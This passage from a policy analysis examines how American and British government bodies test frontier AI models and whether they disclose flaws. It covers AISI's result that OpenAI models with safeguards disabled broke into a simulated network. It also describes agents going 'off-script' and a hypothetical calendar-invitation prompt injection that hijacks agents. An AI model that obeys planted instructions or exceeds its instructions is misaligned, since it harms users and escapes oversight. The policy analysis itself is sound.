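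Experts have mostly doubted Gold Eagle for other reasons. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well and that Congress had given the government's part of it to CISA. He would rather restore CISA's staff than build something new. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

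Moussouris thinks it could be valuable if officials run it well, but she is more worried about fixing flaws than finding them. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she noted that vendors had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. She also questions the choice of the Treasury, because researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and have working relationships with CISA. This concern matters most for disclosure, because people report flaws voluntarily and will go straight to the vendor if they don't know who else in the government will read the report.

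### CAISI loses its public voice

CAISI belongs to NIST, a standards agency that does not collect intelligence and has no reason to break into networks. If a tester's place in government determined how it handled its findings, CAISI should have been among the most open testers.

CAISI was fairly open for a while, and published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Then, on June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting it. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because public results help companies choose safe models and help other researchers.

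The letter doesn't seem to have worked. According to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report published by N+, the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

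Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money. Both could happen. A better-funded CAISI would find more flaws, and if it reported them all to developers, the lack of public results would matter less. But outsiders would have to trust CAISI or the developers that it had done so.

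CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On September 29 Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

The center still publishes advice. On October 16 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten practices for companies whose AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the three agencies call such an event a "control incident" only if nobody told the agent to do what it did. That excludes cases where an agent obeys instructions planted by an attacker. The definition is sensible for studying rogue agents, but it means the guidance gives no special treatment to flaws that let attackers plant instructions, which are the kind a spy agency would most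 like to have.

### AISI publishes with GCHQ's help

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in 2025. It has continued to publish since then, though it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had no planted attack path, so the models had to find their own. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run with the newer model cost $168.

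AISI named the models, gave the costs and listed the test's weaknesses. One was its own mistake, a badly configured router that let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* adds that AISI expects the models' true abilities to exceed what it has shared.

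The NCSC, a branch of a spy agency, had helped to review the security of the simulated network before the test, which improved the civilian institute's test. On the day the results were published, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, used them in public advice telling British organizations to reconsider their risks.

| Body | Parent | Does the parent also spy? | Recent publications on AI models |
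|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Science ministry | No | Detailed results naming two OpenAI models |
| NCSC | GCHQ | Yes | Advice based on AISI's results |
| CAISI | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | No | DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026, then no more test results |
| Super Intelligence Security Center | NSA | Yes | Guidance on AI agents, written with CAISI and CISA |

On this evidence, putting a body in a civilian agency doesn't guarantee openness. CAISI stayed in the same agency throughout 2026, but its instructions from the White House changed. AISI is known to work more closely with a spy agency's cybersecurity staff than CAISI does, yet it publishes more. Four bodies in two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the British government could tell AISI to stop publishing.

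Publishing results is different from telling a developer about a flaw. Nobody has reported that CAISI stopped sending its findings to OpenAI or Anthropic. Zero Energy measured what the models could do, so it provides little evidence of how AISI treats a jailbreak that GCHQ might want. The public record contains more evidence about which agencies communicate with the public than about which ones withhold flaws.

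### The intelligence chief and the NSA's own use of models

In October 2026 the intelligence agencies gained a larger role in AI policy. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other named members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none come from the Commerce Department, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

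Clayton told CNBC in September that AI was a "national security issue", and he opposed a pause in developing it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reported that the task force is concentrating on existing law and isn't a testing body. The task force is expected to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

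That report could recommend a rule for AI flaws, and Clayton would be well placed to apply it because his office oversees the spy agencies. But the same office has been slow to publish its yearly counts of disclosed software vulnerabilities. His background as a prosecutor and financial regulator may make him more interested in disclosure than his predecessors were, but that is only a guess.

The NSA now uses the models it is supposed to judge. Defense One, citing The New York Times, says the agency is experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have also used Mythos to search the government's own code and networks for weaknesses.

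Three days after the executive order, the president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service describes the memorandum as a companion to the order. Together, the two documents make the NSA both a judge of models and a customer for them. These roles give it somewhat different interests, since it should worry about a model that hacks too well but also wants that model as soon as possible.

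### Why the NSA should take part

The best argument for the NSA is that it knows things about hackers' methods that no civilian tester can know. To decide whether a model makes hackers more dangerous, a tester has to compare the model's attacks with the ones hackers already have. The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers and writes exploits itself, so it can recognize when a model has produced something new. A civilian expert might overrate a technique that Russian hackers have used for years, or overlook one that would have taken them years to develop.

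The NSA also has far more resources than CAISI. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools, though he wanted the Commerce Department involved too. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the agency work with CAISI.

This argument is convincing for measuring what models can do. It is weaker for testing safeguards, because AISI's record shows that finding a jailbreak doesn't require secret intelligence. A civilian institute would need help mainly to judge how much harm the jailbreak could do, and the NSA could give that help without having the jailbreak.

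### Why the NSA's interests are a problem

The objection to NSA access is that the agency could use some of the flaws it would find, though not most jailbreaks. An agency testing an unreleased model could learn how to hijack a foreign ministry's AI agents before the ministry had installed them.

According to Defense One, the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax safeguards on certain military uses of its models. The department might want a jailbreak that could get a model to do something its developer refuses to allow. There is no evidence that anyone in the government has tried this. The NSA has special arrangements with Anthropic, and a customer that large can usually negotiate instead. But a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon would have reason to question whether to show one of the Pentagon's agencies exactly how its safeguards work.

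The Congressional Research Service warns that companies that take part may face detailed questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own test attacks on it, and that foreign hackers would have a strong reason to target the systems holding the answers.

### Attack and defense under one roof

Both the NSA and GCHQ employ people who break into computers and people who protect them, and the first group doesn't always get to keep valuable vulnerabilities secret. GCHQ's NCSC reported BlueKeep, and the NSA told Microsoft about the Windows flaw CVE-2020-0601. The NSA's own hackers have sometimes argued for disclosure.

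Intelligence agencies' skill and good judgment are not enough, as the NSA showed when it kept the EternalBlue exploit until someone stole it. The arguments for disclosure were available inside the agency, but they didn't prevail while the exploit was producing good intelligence.

GCHQ gives its defenders a stronger position than the NSA does, because the NCSC has its own name and public reputation and usually chairs the board that decides whether to disclose a flaw. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center hasn't published a promise like the NCSC's about the AI flaws that reach it, though the NCSC's promise doesn't cover flaws that GCHQ's own staff discover.

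Whether a flaw is disclosed could depend on which part of government tests the model. Suppose a government team testing an unreleased model finds that hidden text in a calendar invitation can take control of any agent built on the model. If the team belongs to AISI, a civilian institute, it will probably tell the developer's engineers at their next meeting. To keep the flaw secret, GCHQ would have to hear about it quickly and persuade AISI to stay silent, which would put AISI's access to future models at risk.

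If the NSA finds the flaw, the finding may be classified from the start, so someone has to approve its release before the developer can be told. The agency's hackers may learn of it first, and some of them may already have a target in mind, such as a foreign ministry. The defenders can still persuade the agency to disclose the flaw, as they did with CVE-2020-0601, but they have to do so before the developer is told, whereas AISI reports the flaw unless somebody objects in time.

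The tester's place in government affects what happens to a flaw by default, though it probably doesn't decide every case. Defaults matter most when people are busy and nobody outside is watching. The difference may delay disclosure by only a few days for a jailbreak that helps with ordinary crime, but it could be years for a flaw that lets attackers hijack AI agents.

Zero Energy suggests a way to get most of the benefit of a spy agency's knowledge with less of the risk. The NCSC's experts improved AISI's test, and AISI ran it and published the results. The NSA could similarly help CAISI by telling its testers which attacks would be most dangerous and by comparing a model's techniques with secret ones. CAISI would not have to send back working jailbreaks or details of a developer's safeguards. AISI may share more with GCHQ than it appears to, since the amount isn't public.

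The NSA would still need direct access for its classified benchmark, and it would find some flaws while running it. The "use" terms in the White House framework could require the agency to report those flaws to the developer and forbid it to use them for anything else. The companies that saw the draft in August know whether it includes these terms. If it doesn't, they could ask for them before they hand over their next model.
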